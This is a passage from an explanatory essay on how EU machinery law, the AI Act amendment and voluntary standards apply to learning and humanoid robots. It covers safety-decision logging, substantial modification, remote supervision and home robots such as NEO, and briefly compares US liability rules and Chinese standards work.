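Every machine's control system must keep a log of interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded after sale, for five years after each upload. An intervention here seems to mean a change somebody makes to the machine, not an action by the enforcer. A machine with a self-evolving system must also record data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems and keep the data for one year. The dispute about frozen models therefore also affects this duty.

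A checker with fixed rules can easily meet the second duty. At 20 decisions a second for 12 hours a day, it would make 864,000 decisions a day. If each record took 100 bytes, an illustrative figure that leaves enough room for the distance, the speed, the robustness and the action taken, a year's records would occupy about 32 gigabytes. A vision-based checker that stored a 100-kilobyte image with each decision would need about 32 terabytes a year. The maker could save images only when the enforcer stepped in, but that would leave out the cases in which the recogniser missed someone.

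Images from a care home also raise privacy problems. Mahler notes that the EU's data protection law allows companies to keep personal data only as long as they need them, a limit that the Machinery Regulation's recording rules do not mention. Those rules provide for the records only so that a maker can demonstrate compliance to an authority on request. Injured residents would also want the records, but would have to use other laws to get them.

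### Rules updated after sale

Installing a new safety rule on a robot can make the installer its legal manufacturer. This happens if the change is a "substantial modification", meaning that the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and that it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength.

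| Change to the care home robot | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Staff raise the distance from 1.0 m to 1.5 m, within a range the maker has assessed | The maker planned it, so it is not a substantial modification |
| The maker sends out an update that it planned and assessed before sale | Not a substantial modification, but the robot must log the new version |
| A contractor adds a rule that lets the robot use a landing by the stairs, and has to connect a new drop sensor to the safety controller | Probably substantial, so the contractor takes on the manufacturer's duties |
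| A contractor lowers the distance to 0.5 m and adds nothing else | Unclear, because the danger grows but the contractor may claim that no new protective device is necessary |

The last case exposes a weakness in the definition, although the maker should also have built the robot so that nobody could make a hazardous change to the setting. In April 2026 the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) described slow progress on guidance about substantial modification.

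A private owner who modifies a robot for personal use does not become its manufacturer. A parent who writes a bad rule about the nursery therefore does not take on a manufacturer's duties, but the rule could still endanger the child. The European Union (2023) asks makers in its recitals to allow for consumers' lesser knowledge and experience. For a home robot, this is a good reason to let owners add restrictions but never remove the built-in ones.

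### Supervising a robot that moves by itself

A mobile robot is autonomous under the Machinery Regulation if it performs its essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. Such a robot must either work in an enclosed area with guards or protective devices, or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles that could create a risk. The risk assessment may call for both. The earlier Digits behind barriers match the first option. Digit 5 is meant to match the second, which a home robot would also have to meet.

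Such a machine also needs, "where relevant", a supervisory function that lets a person monitor it remotely. The supervisor does not have to watch all the time, but must receive an alert when a dangerous or unforeseen situation requires action. The supervisor may only start the robot, stop it or move it to a safe position, and only when able to see the robot and its surroundings, directly or through cameras. The robot must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. Mahler points out that the Regulation doesn't specify when supervision is necessary or how a company should staff it.

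An enforcer has to run on the robot, because the robot must perform its safety functions itself even while a supervisor is giving orders. It must also reject a supervisor's order to start if someone is in the way. If the robot needs the supervisory function and loses the network, the enforcer must bring it to a safe state, which may take a two-legged robot several seconds.

A remote worker who steers the robot through a task does more than a supervisor may do. Under the Regulation, that worker would probably count as a driver and the robot as remote-controlled machinery. The robot must then stop automatically if the driver loses control, if the signal confirming the connection does not arrive in time, or if the robot detects a fault in a safety-related part.

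### How the AI Act now applies to machinery

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" AI, such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The Act was originally going to apply to machinery alongside the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly.

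The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a maker will therefore not need a separate AI Act assessment for a vision system that detects people, though the effect depends on what the Commission writes. KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the change came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

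Between January 2027 and August 2028, a robot may have to meet the existing machinery requirements but none of the new AI requirements. A notified body must still assess any learned safety component that falls under Part A during that time.

The new requirements will cover only high-risk AI. An AI system in a machine is high-risk if the product needs a third-party assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. The 2026 amendment defines a safety component as one intended to prevent or reduce risks, or one whose failure would endanger people or property. A VLA that could drive a robot into a resident might fit the second half of that definition. But it is not high-risk if no third-party assessment is needed, so its classification may also depend on what "self-evolving" means.

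After the change, the AI Act's high-risk requirements will still apply directly to medical devices, including robots, from 2 August 2028. Software that infers a patient's emotions from their face is also high-risk, whether or not it runs on a robot, and must meet those requirements from 2 December 2027.

### What a harmonised standard does for a maker

Annex III sets goals, such as that a machine must be stable enough not to fall over. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, turn these goals into tests and numbers. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a maker who follows that standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. Following the standard is voluntary, but a maker who does not follow it must explain in the technical file how the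 robot meets each requirement.

As of April 2026, the first list of harmonised standards under the new Regulation had not been published. The Commission intends to carry over most of the standards recognised under the old directive, according to *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* from CECE, the European construction equipment association. EUROGIP reported in August that no harmonised standard under the Regulation yet covered AI. Until one does, makers of high-risk AI may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act. For everything else, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises basing the risk assessment on current technical standards and also considering the state of science and technology, to avoid liability.

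For humanoids the gap will last longer. ISO 25785-1 is due in May 2028, about 16 months after the Regulation takes effect, and publication by ISO does not make a standard harmonised in the EU. Until a harmonised standard exists, makers have to argue compliance from the text of Annex III, which suits balancing robots poorly. Machines must normally cut power to their motors once they have stopped. They may keep it on for operational reasons if they monitor and maintain the stop, so a humanoid that stands still under power might comply. The requirement not to fall over has no similar exception. A maker could invoke a general clause that accepts coming as close to a goal as the state of the art allows, but would need strong evidence that nobody could do better.

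A maker does not need an outside assessment just because no standard exists. Annex I has no category for humanoids, so a maker may sell a humanoid with a conventional safety function on its own declaration. The Commission can add a category if the risk is serious and no harmonised standard covers it. Humanoids are a reasonable candidate, since a machine that may fall on someone is almost as dangerous as a vehicle lift, which is already in Part A.

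### Robots for the home

A home robot may not fall under the Machinery Regulation. The Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that are covered by the EU's laws on electrical or radio equipment, such as a robot vacuum cleaner with Wi-Fi. It is debatable whether a humanoid that folds laundry counts as a household appliance. If it does, it must still be safe under the radio equipment law, but the Machinery Regulation's detailed provisions on learning, records and supervision would not apply. The same robot could therefore face stricter rules in a warehouse than in a home.

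Two voluntary standards deal with such robots more directly. One, ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers personal care robots: mobile servants, devices that physically assist people, and robots that carry them. It sets requirements for stopping, speed, force, stability and limits on where the robot may operate. A forbidden-area rule could therefore be a safety function if its sensors and controller were reliable enough. The European version was a harmonised standard under the old directive. ISO's revision extends the scope from personal care robots to service robots in general, so a certificate should name the edition.

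UL 3300 is a North American standard for consumer and commercial robots used for service, communication, information, education and entertainment. It covers electrical and fire hazards and movement near people. Both standards are more useful for testing the functions that limit damage when a VLA misbehaves than for testing the VLA itself, because neither can establish that it will behave sensibly in every kitchen.

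1X's home humanoid, NEO, is one example of how a maker may approach the problem. 1X opened orders in October 2025 at $20,000, with the first American deliveries planned for 2026. The company emphasises NEO's low weight of about 30 kg, soft covering and tendon-driven joints. Owners can set areas that the robot must not enter, and a remote worker can take over tasks it cannot yet do.

Low weight is the best of these measures because it still works when the software fails. If the centre of mass is at half the robot's height, NEO releases about 250 joules when it falls over, compared with more than 1,100 for Digit 5. But 250 joules can injure a toddler. None of these features means that a robot is certified under ISO 13482 or UL 3300. A buyer should ask for a certificate that names the standard, the edition and the functions tested, and check whether it covers the forbidden areas or whether they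 are only a convenience feature.

### The United States and China

In the United States, no federal agency has to approve an ordinary robot before sale. In a warehouse, the main duty falls on the employer, who must keep the workplace free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. Robot standards help to show which hazards the industry recognises and how an employer could have reduced them. The employer's duty does not protect a family at home. The maker of a consumer robot must report certain dangerous defects to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which can seek a recall, but that usually happens after the robot is in use.

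Product liability gives makers a further incentive to include an enforcer. In many US states, an injured person can win by showing that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the accident. If competitors sell robots with a working enforcer, a maker without one will find it harder to defend its design. The enforcer's records could help either side, since they show whether the rule was active and what the sensors measured. European makers face liability too. New EU rules that expressly treat software as a product apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. Unlike a US maker, a European maker must also complete a technical file before selling the robot.

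China is trying to produce the missing standards quickly. In 2026 it published a standards system for humanoid robots and embodied AI that covers components, computing, complete robots, their uses, safety and ethics. A draft guideline sets a target of at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028. Common test methods could help buyers compare robots long before the international standard is ready. But the target covers only the number of standards, and many Chinese national standards are only recommendations. A standard on stopping distances, for example, would protect people far more if the government made it mandatory or buyers wrote it into their contracts.
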